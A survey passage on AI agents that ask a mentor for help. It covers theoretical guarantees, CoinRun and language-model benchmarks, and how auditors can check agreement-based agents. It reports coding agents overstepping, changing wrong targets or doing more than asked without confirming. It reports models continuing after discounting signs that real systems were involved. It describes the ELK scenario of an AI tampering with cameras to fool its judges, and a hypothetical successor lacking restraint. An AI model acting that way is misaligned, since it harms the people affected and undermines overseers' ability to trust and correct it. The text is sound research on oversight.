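Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, limit the total risk instead of the average loss. A low average risk is not enough, because an agent with a 0.1% risk per step gets through 1,000 steps without a catastrophe only 37% of the time. At each step, the agent sees a state x and either acts or asks a mentor. The payoff μ(x, y) is the probability that action y causes no catastrophe in state x, and the product of all the payoffs is the agent's probability of avoiding catastrophe for all T steps. Regret is the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe for all T steps minus the agent's.

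The agent never observes the payoffs, because getting through a step safely doesn't reveal how risky it was. It learns only from what the mentor does when asked. To apply these answers elsewhere, it relies on an assumption called *local generalization*. If m(x) is the mentor's action in state x, then for any two states x and x′,

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · distance(x, x′)

With L = 0.1, copying the mentor's action from a state 0.05 away adds at most half a percentage point of risk. The agent then works as follows:

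1. Give a weight to each policy that the mentor might be following, draw one policy at random according to the weights, and consider the action it recommends.
2. Find the nearest remembered state in which the mentor chose that same action.
3. If that state is farther away than a set radius, ask the mentor, do what the mentor does, and remember the state and the answer.
4. Otherwise take the recommended action.
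5. On a random sample of steps, ask anyway, and lower the weight of every policy that would have acted differently from the mentor.

The weights limit the number of mistakes, and the radius limits how much risk each one adds. Suppose states have one dimension, L is 1 and the agent takes a million steps. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it makes about 100 mistakes, each adding at most 1 in 10,000 to the risk, for a total of at most 1%. It also asks about 100,000 questions. For states with n dimensions and T steps, the added risk falls as T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)).

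The guarantee requires the mentor's policy to be in a known class, which is the realizability assumption again. The class must also be learnable, with either a finite *Littlestone dimension* (the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner) or a finite VC dimension. If the Littlestone dimension is finite, the states may arrive in any order. If only the VC dimension is finite, the states must be chosen partly at random, so that an adversary can't pick them exactly.

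Plaut and colleagues prove that without such conditions, any agent whose rate of asking questions approaches zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. In their construction, each state is a random number between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe and the other carries a small risk, highest in the middle of the section. Which action is safe varies arbitrarily between sections, so an answer in one gives no information about the others.

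With 10,000 sections, a million steps and L = 1, an agent that asks 1,000 questions leaves at least 9,000 sections unexplored and can only guess there. It makes about 450,000 mistakes with an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000. The mentor is certain to avoid it. Local generalization limits the risk of each mistake, but not enough to protect an agent that makes this many.

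### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

An agent that only avoids catastrophe may accomplish nothing. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) therefore add reward to the objective. They model the environment as a *Markov decision process*, in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and action. The process may have infinitely many states, some moves may be irreversible, and nobody resets the agent. Regret compares separate runs of the agent and the mentor from the same starting state, so an agent that falls into a trap keeps accumulating regret if the mentor would have avoided it.

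The proof starts from an ordinary learner and turns it into a safe one in three reductions:

1. Take a learner that predicts the mentor's action and sees the right answer after every step. Show it the answer on only about k of the T steps, chosen at random. It then makes at most T/k times as many mistakes as it would in k steps with full feedback.
2. Add the distance check, so that the agent asks in unfamiliar states. The total added risk is now at most L times the radius times the number of mistakes.
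3. Keep the same algorithm, but treat drifting away from the states the mentor would reach as the catastrophe. If the total risk of this is at most D, being in worse states costs at most D per step in expected reward, and the total regret is at most (T + 1) · D.

If we again ignore constants and logarithms, k is about 32,000 for one-dimensional states, a million steps and L = 1, and the agent makes about 32 mistakes. The radius is 0.001, so D is about 0.03 and the regret is about 3% of the highest possible reward.

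Plaut and colleagues say this agent becomes self-sufficient, meaning that the expected number of questions it asks is sublinear in T. As T grows, the share of steps on which it asks approaches zero, but the total number of questions can keep growing. In the one-dimensional case, an agent designed for a million steps asks about 32,000 questions, and one designed for 100 million steps asks about a million.

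### Delegating when an action might be a trap

Kosoy's 2019 agent uses no measure of similarity. It starts with N hypotheses, each describing both how the environment works and how a human advisor behaves in it. The advisor must never enter a trap, whatever the state, and must take an optimal action with a probability of at least some small ε. The algorithm has four steps:

1. At regular intervals, draw a hypothesis according to its current probability and follow the policy that is best under it.
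2. Before each action, check whether any surviving hypothesis implies that the advisor would never take it. If so, delegate the step to the advisor.
3. Update the probabilities by Bayes' rule, using the new state and, after a delegation, the advisor's action.
4. Discard every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

In the example with actions a and b, one hypothesis implies the advisor never takes b, and the other implies the advisor never takes a. Neither action passes the check, so the agent delegates. The advisor takes a, which rules out the second hypothesis, and the agent can take a by itself from then on.

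This applies the unanimity rule to a different question. The surviving hypotheses must all agree that the advisor might take the proposed action, but they can disagree about which action is best. If the true hypothesis is among them, the action can't lead into a trap, because the advisor never takes an action that does. So the agent can act while it is still unsure what is best, and it can end up doing better than its advisor, who may choose the best action only occasionally. Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that their agent's performance approaches the mentor's.

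Each delegation yields an amount of information of at least the order of ηε, and the agent needs at most ln N in total. The number of delegations is therefore on the order of

ln N / (ηε)

For ten hypotheses, η = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, this is about 2,300. The probability of discarding the true hypothesis is at most η(N − 1), or 9% here. With η = 0.001 it would be below 1%, but the agent might delegate ten times as often. Kosoy proves the result only for finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions. The imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda described in 2021 also asks for help when its hypotheses disagree, but it has to match the demonstrator's probabilities, not just stay within the actions an advisor might take.

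### Distance or disagreement

Both of Plaut's algorithms decide when to ask based on the distance between states, while Kosoy's asks when hypotheses disagree. But a distance rule is in effect a disagreement rule for a very large hypothesis class, made up of all the risk functions that satisfy local generalization and fit the mentor's answers. Close to a state where the mentor chose an action, that action is nearly as safe as what the mentor would choose under all of these functions, but farther away it is dangerous under some of them. An agent that asks whenever one of the functions allows too much added risk therefore asks when the nearest relevant answer is too far away. The same reasoning applies to Khosravani's balls around labelled images.

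If the mentor climbs at the ledge in CoinRun, an agent that compares goals can use that answer to discard "go right" for every level, while an agent that uses the distance check applies it only to similar screens. But the agent using the distance check can detect an unfamiliar situation even if every goal on the list is wrong. The limit on how bad each mistake can be holds even if the policy class doesn't contain the mentor's policy, but the limit on the number of mistakes requires that it does.

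When the goal is ambiguous, much depends on how the agent measures similarity. In raw pixels, a screen with the coin on a ledge is almost identical to one without it. If the mentor has often kept going right on screens without the coin, an agent that measures distance in pixels will run past the coin whenever it draws the policy "go right". Local generalization then holds only for a very large L, and the guarantee weakens in proportion. A new background colour, by contrast, changes nearly every pixel, so the agent asks for help even though all the goals recommend the same move. The distance check therefore prevents goal misgeneralization only if the similarity measure already reflects the features on which the goals differ, and designers who never thought about the coin are unlikely to provide such a measure.

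### How demanding the assumptions are

Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm wide, which probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumps at 3 mm, a suitable distance measure has to place the two spots far apart. The agent doesn't need to know the features behind the measure or the value of L, but it needs exact distances to the nearest remembered states. The researchers compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which remains an open problem.

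Even with a perfect measure, the number of questions depends heavily on the number of dimensions, because the mentor's answers must cover the whole space. The table applies the 2025 bound, leaving out constants and logarithms and assuming states lie within a region of width 1. The last row uses the 512 image features from Khosravani's experiments.

| Dimensions | Share of steps with a question, in a million steps | Steps needed for a share of 1% |
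|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10^8 |
| 2 | 10% | 10^12 |
| 10 | 53% | 10^44 |
| 512 | 99% | 10^2,052 |

These are worst-case figures, and real states may fill only a small part of the space. Plaut and colleagues also suggest giving the agent a set of the mentor's past decisions at the start, so that it doesn't have to rely only on questions to cover the space.

The two approaches also require different things of the mentor. Kosoy's advisor must avoid traps in every state, including states that only the agent's actions could have led to. Even an excellent driver might not meet this requirement, because they may never have had to recover from the kind of skid in which the agent asks for help. Plaut's mentors may make mistakes, but the agent is then only guaranteed to be about as safe as they are. If the mentor has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent may have the same chance.

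### Acting without a mentor, and stopping

Sometimes no mentor is available. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) considers an agent that can always either abstain safely, for a reward of 0, or follow an existing policy that works well in familiar conditions. The policy's reward can change by at most L per unit of distance, so its worst possible loss grows with distance from those conditions. The agent always abstains outside a trusted region. It divides this region into small cells and follows the policy in each cell until the results show that doing so is harmful.

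If inputs keep coming from one distribution, regret grows roughly as T^((n+1)/(n+2)), apart from the reward the agent misses by abstaining outside the region. But if every input is at a distance of T, no agent can achieve sublinear regret, because trying the policy once could lose about as much reward as following it for all T steps could gain. The method also requires the agent to observe a reward after acting, which a CoinRun agent usually can't do after training.

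*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends Rejectron, an algorithm that rejects inputs on which consistent hypotheses disagree, to sequences of actions. The agent follows one policy that fits an expert's demonstrations and compares it with a few *validators*, other policies that also fit. It stops permanently the first time a validator would act differently. Choosing the validators requires recordings of the states the expert passes through in the new environment, but not of the expert's actions there.

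The method doesn't need a measure of distance between states, and the number of validators doesn't depend on the length of the task or the number of policies. But with a million possible policies, it takes about 2.1 million demonstrations and as many recordings to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the agent stops in at most 10% of familiar runs and that its regret is at most 10% of the highest possible cost. The regret bound is an average over runs, so it allows rare fatal runs. It also counts only costs before the agent stops, so it is more useful for a car that can pull over than for an aircraft in flight.

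*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that uses a Bayesian average over all computable environments. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also considers environments in which they can fall to −L. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from trying something new and may have a great deal to lose. It hands control to a mentor whenever the reward it expects falls to −1 or below. It also does so at random times, less and less often, to learn from the mentor.

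Averaging is safe here because the possible loss is so large. As with Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, the caution comes from models that turn bad after some new event E. A large enough L lets even an improbable one of these lower the average below −1. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent never causes E on its own initiative before a mentor has caused it, provided that

L ≥ 2^(K + C)

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises E, and C is a constant. The agent also eventually does about as well as its best mentor on almost all steps. But their bound on how much worse it does in the meantime grows at least as fast as L². For an event that takes 100 bits to describe, L must be at least 10^30 even if C is zero, and the bound then guarantees nothing until about 10^183 steps have passed.

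The exact agent isn't computable, and it avoids harmless new events as well as harmful ones. It might also build a successor that lacks the same restraint, and a mentor who takes over later may be unable to stop that successor.

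## Agents that ask for help: experiments

The guarantees for agents with a mentor assume that the agent has either a list of hypotheses that includes the right one or a good measure of how similar two states are. A trained network has neither, so it's an open question whether anything inside it could be used to decide when to ask. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested this on CoinRun with a moved coin. They knew of no earlier study of asking for help as a remedy for goal misgeneralization.

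### CoinRun with a mentor

The researchers trained an agent on ordinary levels with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. They trained a second agent, the mentor, on levels with the coin in random places. The first agent then played 1,000 levels with a moved coin, and at each step it could let the mentor choose the action.

The reward included no penalty for asking for help, because the value of a mentor's time varies so much between applications. Instead, the researchers recorded the share of steps on which the agent asked, and compared triggers at equal shares. If the agent asks on 10% of steps with either of two triggers but gets the coin more often with one, that trigger is better at identifying when to ask.

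The first five triggers used the agent's own scores for its possible moves. The agent asked when one of these conditions held:

- The probability of its most likely move was low.
- The raw score (logit) behind that probability was low.
- The probability of the move it had just drawn was low.
- The logit of that move was low.
- The entropy of its move probabilities was high.

The researchers ran the agent on ordinary levels and used percentiles of the values they saw there to decide what counted as low or high. With a threshold at the 20th percentile, the agent asked for help on about 20% of steps in the new levels.

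With each of the five triggers, the agent got the coin more often than it did alone, even with very little help, and no trigger was significantly better than the others. But the agent asked for help mostly at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin and the level had failed to end, and rarely when it reached the coin in the middle.

Two more triggers used Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector that learns to map familiar inputs close to a central point and scores a new input by its distance from that point. One version used the raw screen and the other used the activations in the agent's second-to-last layer. Both did better than the five confidence triggers, though the raw-screen version was only barely better, perhaps because a coin covers so few pixels. The activation version triggered requests for help throughout the level, but the researchers found no correlation between these requests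 and the appearance of the coin.

An agent that ignored the screen and asked for help at random, with a fixed probability per step, clearly beat all five confidence triggers and did about as well as Deep SVDD. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests work because some of them come early. An agent that asks on 10% of steps gets at least one move from the mentor in 65% of ten-step stretches, so it often gets help before it passes the coin. Doing better than an unaided agent is therefore weak evidence that a trigger detects goal ambiguity, because part of the improvement comes from having the mentor play some of the game.

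### A network that ignores the coin

To find out how much better a trigger could be, the researchers trained two policies directly on levels with a moved coin. At each step, these policies chose between the agent's move and the mentor's. One policy received the screen as input, and the other received only the features from the agent's second-to-last layer. Both got the coin far more often than any of the triggers did, and more often than the mentor playing alone. The two policies serve only as a reference, because designers normally can't train on the deployment environment.

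| What the policy saw | Share of steps with a question, coin present | Share of steps with a question, coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| The screen | 11.4% | 0% |
| The agent's internal features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The policy that saw the screen asked for help when the coin appeared. The other policy asked for help near ledges, whether or not there was a coin. This worked well without any information about coins because the coin was on a ledge in many levels.

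Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features don't represent the coin at all. This is plausible because the agent could earn the full reward in training by going right. But the evidence is indirect, since a policy trained by reinforcement learning may fail to use a weak signal in its input. Training a classifier to detect the coin from the same features would be a more direct test.

If they are right, comparing goals built on these features can't help. Let φ(x) be the features that the network computes for screen x, and let every hypothesis h choose its move from φ(x) alone. Take two screens that differ only in whether there is a coin on the ledge, x₁ with it and x₀ without. If the network ignores the coin, then φ(x₁) = φ(x₀), and therefore

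h(φ(x₁)) = h(φ(x₀)) for every h

If all the hypotheses agree on continuing to run when the ledge is empty, as it often is in ordinary levels, they also agree on continuing to run when the coin is there. Adding hypotheses, changing the voting rule or measuring distance between features doesn't change this. "Get the coin" isn't in the hypothesis class, because no function of these features can express it. Realizability fails even though the designers know they want the coin.

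The same limit applies to Khosravani's classification heads and to reward models that share a frozen network. DivDis partly avoids it by training the shared part of the network together with the heads, on inputs that include the new setting. The policy that saw the screen shows that the pixels contain the necessary information. To use that information, an agent has to form its candidate goals from the raw input, or from features learned for a broader purpose than earning the training reward, such as predicting the next screen.

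### A benchmark for handing over control

Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, extended the experiment to 19 environments and called the result YRC-Bench, for "yield and request control". The benchmark has three grid worlds, 11 video games and five tasks for a simulated robot arm. A novice masters one version of each environment and then faces a harder or unfamiliar one, where an expert is available. A coordination policy decides at every step which of them acts, although it had no access to the expert during training.

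This benchmark penalizes help by subtracting α · R̄ from the agent's score for each step the expert takes, where R̄ is the expert's average reward per step and α is between 0 and 1. Suppose the expert earns 10 points in 100 steps, so R̄ is 0.1. With α = 0.5, an agent that leaves the whole game to the expert scores 10 − 100 × 0.05 = 5 points. An agent that also earns 10 points in 100 steps, but uses the expert for only 20 of them, scores 10 − 20 × 0.05 = 9. Because users will disagree about α, the final score combines results over its whole range.

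Designers also have to choose an agent's threshold for asking for help before they see the new environment. Danesh and colleagues do this by simulating the problem in the old environment. A less-trained copy of the novice takes the novice's role, the real novice takes the expert's, and they use the threshold that works best. Methods that used this procedure came first in 14 of the 19 environments. Choosing among the same candidate policies by their results in the real test setting improved scores very little, with two main exceptions, one of which was CoinRun.

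The researchers compared 23 methods and more than 2,600 policies, and no method came first in more than three environments. Asking for help at random, with a probability chosen in rehearsal, was again surprisingly strong. Confidence scores clearly beat Deep SVDD in ten environments. The researchers also trained an oracle by reinforcement learning, with full access to the expert and the test environment. Other methods came close to the oracle in three environments, but in all five robot tasks they fell short of even its weakest version. Letting the oracle propose the candidate policies raised performance substantially in ten environments. The researchers conclude that the main problem is that policies comparing one number with a threshold are too simple.

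The oracle did better in 15 of the 19 environments when it could see the raw observations and not just the novice's features or move probabilities. This fits the finding about the coin, since a network trained only to act seems to hold little usable information about when it needs help.

The CoinRun test in YRC-Bench moves from easy levels to hard ones but doesn't move the coin. The novice fails on the hard levels because it lacks skill, which may well make it unsure of its moves, whereas an agent that has learned the wrong goal can be sure of every move. A good score on the benchmark is therefore not yet evidence that an agent would notice an ambiguous goal.

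### Robots that ask

Asking is easier if the agent can list the possible meanings of an instruction. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) used a language model to do this for robots. If someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter, their system KnowNo works as follows:

1. A language model writes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
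2. The model assigns a probability to each option.
3. Conformal prediction, calibrated on 400 labelled scenarios, discards the options whose probability is too low.
4. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

For tasks with several steps, the system calibrates on the lowest probability the model gives to any correct step in the sequence, so the guarantee covers the whole task.

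In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to preferences it only partly knew. It succeeded in 74% of trials, against a target of 75% and a rate of 38% without help, but it asked for help on 58% of steps and in 92% of trials. With a simpler rule, which added options until their combined probability was high enough, the robot succeeded about as often but asked on 72% of steps. In a set of kitchen tasks, plans succeeded just as often with a worse language model, but the share of tasks with a question rose from 67% to 86%.

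The fifth option partly addresses the realizability problem, because it lets the robot treat its own list as incomplete. It helps only when the model gives that option enough probability. Ren and colleagues also tried varying the prompt 20 times and counting the answers, as with an ensemble. In some scenarios the correct option never came up, so it had a probability of zero. KnowNo's guarantee has the usual limits of conformal prediction and also requires people to answer faithfully.

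Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, look for ambiguity in the training data. Suppose a person shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee across a table. The person always keeps the cup upright but passes a laptop at varying distances. Perhaps the person doesn't care about the laptop, or perhaps steering the arm took too much attention. In their model, the probability that the person demonstrates a certain path is proportional to

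exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ)

where φᵢ measures feature i along the path, θᵢ is how much the person cares about that feature, and βᵢ is how consistently the demonstrations reflect this. If βᵢ is zero, every value of θᵢ fits the data equally well.

The robot starts from a list of features that a language model selected as relevant to the task. It measures how much each feature varies between demonstrations and compares this with simulated demonstrations in which the demonstrator did or didn't take the feature into account. It then names the features that probably got too little attention, for example by saying it is uncertain about the distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations. It learns from the combined data, relying on the old demonstrations for the features that already had attention and on the new ones for the features it named.

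In simulations with ten initial demonstrations and up to five more, this generally recovered the intended reward better than asking about random features. In a study with 12 people and a real arm, naming the feature improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a normalized scale. Asking without guidance lowered it by 0.018, and first showing people the robot's current behaviour lowered it by 0.016. But the benefit depended on knowing which demonstrations to trust for which feature. When the researchers weighted the data from all three conditions in this way, the differences were no longer significant. Naming the feature didn't reduce people's workload. Five of the 12 people preferred it, and five preferred to watch the robot first. People who watched first often misjudged which feature was the problem. The robot always named the right feature in this study, so only the simulations tested whether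 it can find that feature itself.

The method would probably miss the ambiguity in CoinRun. It looks for features that vary too much, but every successful training run ends at both the coin and the wall. Both features would look carefully controlled, so the robot would not ask about either. Merker and colleagues also assume that the list of candidate features is given, so the robot never asks about a feature missing from the list.

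### Whether language-model agents ask

Language models learn from much broader data than a CoinRun agent, so they are less likely to lack the relevant concept altogether, but they may still not ask for help when they need it. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* by putting three to five gaps into each of 300 programming and database tasks. Each gap is a piece of missing, ambiguous or contradictory information, and a simulated human fills it if the agent asks about it. In the table, a task counts as passed if one of three attempts succeeds.

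| Model and type of task | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, databases | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, databases | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4, databases | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, programming | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, programming | 85% | 5% | 36% | 48% |
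| GPT-5.4, programming | 67% | 1% | 27% | 52% |

Newer models have since replaced all three. Most of the gaps become visible only during the work. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to ask its questions about the database tasks without exploring the databases, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. An agent can't clear up everything at the start, so it has to keep checking whether its next step depends on something it doesn't know.

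The timing of a question can matter as much as its content. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave agents the missing information at fixed points in a task. In short tasks with an unclear goal, agents succeeded in 78% of cases when they learned the goal after a tenth of the work, 50% after three tenths and 39% after seven tenths, compared with 40% when they never learned it. In software repair, even very late information helped, and in simulated office work the timing of goal information had no reliable effect.

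When agents were free to ask, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, the first question came about halfway through, much like the CoinRun agent that asks at the wall. But these sessions used the office tasks, so it isn't clear that the delay hurt the agents' performance much.

### Missing goals and missing constraints

More recent models still ask too rarely, and least of all where the gap is hardest to see. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, tested five models, including GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4 versions, in four *harnesses*, the software that supplies a model with context and runs its tools. They wrote variants of 48 tasks with one kind of information blurred or missing, and ran everything three times, for 20,160 runs in all. The agents got no reply if they asked. These are the results for missing information:

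| What was missing | Task completed | Constraints respected | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context, such as which data to use | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints, such as which files are off limits | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0% |

An agent often can't finish a task when the goal is missing, which makes the omission noticeable, but when a constraint is missing it finishes as usual and breaks a rule that nobody told it about. This is like the CoinRun agent whose designers also want the monsters left unharmed. The scoring is harsh because an agent can't always guess an unstated rule, but people often leave rules unstated.

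Huang and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if every agent that asked had received the full instructions. Success would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0 to 3.2% when constraints were missing. Since fully informed agents succeed about three quarters of the time, the 3.2% suggests that agents asked in only about 4% of the runs with missing constraints. How often agents asked depended more on the harness than on the model. They asked in an average of 26.6% of runs in one harness and 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three.

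An agent ought to ask for help more often when the stakes are higher, as it would under Chow's rule. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found little sign of this in coding agents that maintain software systems. They wrote 2,208 instructions for tasks such as deleting old files, varying how clearly each one stated the action and its target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread to shared systems. The agents could act without confirmation. In 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted, depending on the agent and model, they changed the wrong thing or did more than the task required. Vague targets were the main cause of changes to the wrong thing. Hints that the action could do widespread damage barely made the agents less likely to act.

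Something similar has happened outside benchmarks. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models were told during cybersecurity tests that they were in a simulation, but were connected to real systems. The models tended to discount evidence that their surroundings were real and continued the task, although one stopped when it realised its mistake.

### Training agents to ask

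Training can improve how models ask for help. In the HiL-Bench study, Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for asking about more of the gaps and asking fewer irrelevant questions. The model asked better questions and passed more tasks, and training on one type of task also helped with the other. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a model trained to ask only questions that are relevant to a programming task and that the user can answer. This model matched GPT-5's performance while asking an average of 3.0 questions per task, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5.

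An agent can also learn to ask too many questions, and a test in which every task is missing information may not reveal this. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore leaves half of its tasks complete. In online shopping, for instance, it removes words such as "black" or "leather" from only half of the requests, so questions about the rest are unnecessary. *LHAW* (2026) varies how burdensome the agent believes a question is and measures how much each question improves the result.

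People had to create the gaps in HiL-Bench before a model could learn to find them. The transfer between programming and database tasks suggests that the model learned more than a list of known gaps, but both kinds of task contained the same three types of gap. Asking can also misgeneralize, as it did with Gopher. A model that has learned to ask about missing file names and vague dates may still fail to ask about two goals that have agreed in every example it has seen.

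## Checking the assumptions before relying on agreement

An agent that acts only where its goals agree can have high coverage, ask few questions and make no errors in testing, even if one of the assumptions behind it is false. Someone who has to approve such an agent therefore needs to know how each false assumption would show up, if at all.

### When the intended goal is missing

Suppose an assistant clears old files from a company's shared drive, and it learns which to delete from a mentor's decisions on 1,000 files. Three rules each fit all the decisions: delete files nobody has opened for a year, delete files nobody has edited for a year, and delete files nobody has copied for a year. The mentor actually follows the first rule but keeps anything the lawyers need for a court case. The lawyers needed none of the 1,000 files.

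The drive holds 10,000 more files. The three rules agree on 9,800 of them, including 300 old files that all three delete even though the lawyers need them. The assistant needs at most two answers about the other 200 files to find out which of its rules is best.

| What the auditor can measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Questions asked | 2 |
| Coverage | 99.98% |
| Agreement on the files it handled alone | 100% |
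| Errors on test files like the first 1,000 | 0 |
| **What the auditor can't see** | |
| Selective risk on the new files | 3% |

If "keep" and "delete" are the only possible answers, the mentor's answers can't reveal that the intended rule is missing from the assistant's set. The assistant asks only when its remaining rules disagree, so either answer matches at least one of them. It therefore never eliminates every rule, which would have been a clear sign of the problem. With three or more possible actions, the mentor may choose one that no remaining rule recommends, and the assistant should treat that as a warning.

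Taylor and colleagues wrote that an ideal learner would notice patterns that none of its hypotheses can model well, and flag the predictions that might be wrong as a result. No general method does this. Agnostic KWIK learning allows for some mismatch between its hypotheses and the world, but it can require a huge number of questions. A missing goal is also harder to spot when it isn't on any written list, as with the CoinRun network that seemed not to represent the coin.

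The most direct test is to check decisions on which the hypotheses agree. Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* proposes that people label a random subset of the decisions a system makes in use, chosen only after the system has made them. If the system can't predict which decisions people will check, it can't behave differently on those, so its performance on them fairly represents its performance on the rest.

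If the company checks 1% of the assistant's decisions, it has a 95% chance of checking at least one of the 300 files. But if such files kept coming, the assistant would delete 99 of them on average before a check caught one. This may be acceptable if the company has backups. Paul Christiano made a similar distinction on the podcast AXRP (2021). If the reward function is good and no single decision can do much harm, developers can keep retraining a system on its mistakes, but they can't wait for a mistake when one decision can be catastrophic.

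### When the mentor is wrong

Under the unanimity rule, a single wrong answer eliminates the intended goal. If a mentor gets 1% of answers wrong, the intended goal has a 13% chance of remaining after 200 questions. Repeating the questions can expose these errors. Two independent answers to the same yes-or-no question would differ about 2% of the time, giving about four contradictions over 200 questions. Taking the majority of three answers to each question raises the chance of keeping the intended goal to 94%.

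Repetition doesn't help if the mentor makes the same mistake every time. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe a case in which the mentor can judge only how things look. An AI operates the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. One part of the AI predicts what the camera will show after a sequence of actions, and the AI searches for actions whose predicted videos look good to human judges. Some of those actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera.

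To predict the video correctly, the AI has to take the tampering into account. The researchers therefore consider training a *reporter*, an extra output that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in place. They train it on cases simple enough for people to be confident of the answer. Two kinds of reporter fit these labels perfectly:

- The *direct translator* reports what the AI's own model implies about the diamond.
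- The *human simulator* reports what a person would conclude from watching the video.

"Is safe" and "looks safe" are consistent hypotheses that disagree on exactly the videos where the tampering fools people. An agent that kept both would notice the disagreement and ask. The mentor would see a diamond on the screen and answer "safe", which would eliminate the direct translator. The agent would learn the wrong goal even though it had asked about the right video, and it would have no reason to ask again. Christiano and colleagues point out that any mistake in the original labels has the same effect, because the human simulator reproduces the mistake and the direct translator doesn't.

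More cameras would help for a while, but the researchers don't want to depend on them, because a more capable AI may find plans that fool those too. An agent could instead refuse any plan on which the two reporters differ, whatever the mentor answers. This would protect the diamond as long as the direct translator is in the set, but the agent would also refuse some harmless plans.

An auditor can test the mentor's judgment by staging tampering, showing the mentor only the camera's view and recording how many cases the mentor catches. If the mentor misses 12 of 40 swaps, the agent shouldn't eliminate a hypothesis just because the mentor answered "safe". A perfect score is less informative, because auditors can stage only the tricks they know. Auditors should also record what the mentor could see and how long the mentor had to answer. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that when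 human oversight fails, the cause is often a design decision outside the overseer's control.

### When waiting is costly

Kosoy's argument for a weighted rule assumes that asking instead of acting never makes an agent's safe behaviour unsafe. In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Kosoy added that this assumption should be questioned, and Christiano asked whether all the aligned systems might stop at the same time.

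Suppose 1,000 agents each make one decision an hour and ask a mentor about 1% of their decisions. If their questions are unrelated, about ten arrive each hour, and one mentor can answer them all at five minutes each. But agents with the same training data have the same disagreement region. A new event, such as a pandemic, could make all 1,000 ask in the same hour and none in the next 99. The average would still be 1%, but one mentor would need 83 hours to answer. If the agents shared a single answer, they could all resume at once, but a mistake in it would affect all of them. Auditors should record the largest number of agents waiting at once and the longest wait, as well as the average abstention rate.

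People also get tired. In *Trial without Error* (2017), a person watched every frame and blocked catastrophic moves while agents learned Atari games. After 4.5 hours, a program trained to imitate the person took over, because watching 100 million steps at one per second would take more than three years without a break. *Human in the counterfactual loop* similarly proposes that a system needing feedback consult a person with a small probability, such as 0.001%, and otherwise act on its prediction of the person's answer. A million questions would then require about ten consultations. But the predictor also learns from human judgments, and several predictors may fit those judgments yet differ on a new question.

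Auditors can easily measure the mentor's fatigue by mixing questions with known answers into the mentor's queue and comparing the error rates in the first and last hours of a shift.

Pressure from competitors is harder to test for. In the AXRP interview, Christiano described an algorithm whose outputs are especially likely to be valuable and also especially likely to lead to disaster, for reasons its owner doesn't understand. An owner who doesn't use the outputs leaves value for competitors to take, so the people willing to accept the risk end up with the most influence. An agent that waits for answers has the same disadvantage against one that never asks. No laboratory test would show this pressure, but it may show later, when operators lower the required level of agreement or turn the questions off. If such changes were logged, reviewers could at least tell that the agent in use is no longer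 the one that passed the audit.

### An audit procedure

The following tests cover most of these failures:

1. Plant ambiguities in the training data and record how many the agent flags.
2. Plot selective risk against coverage on data that differ from the training data.
3. Remove the intended goal from the set and record whether any warning appears.
4. Compare the questions the agent asks with the questions it needs.
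5. Work out what error rate the number of error-free trials can support.

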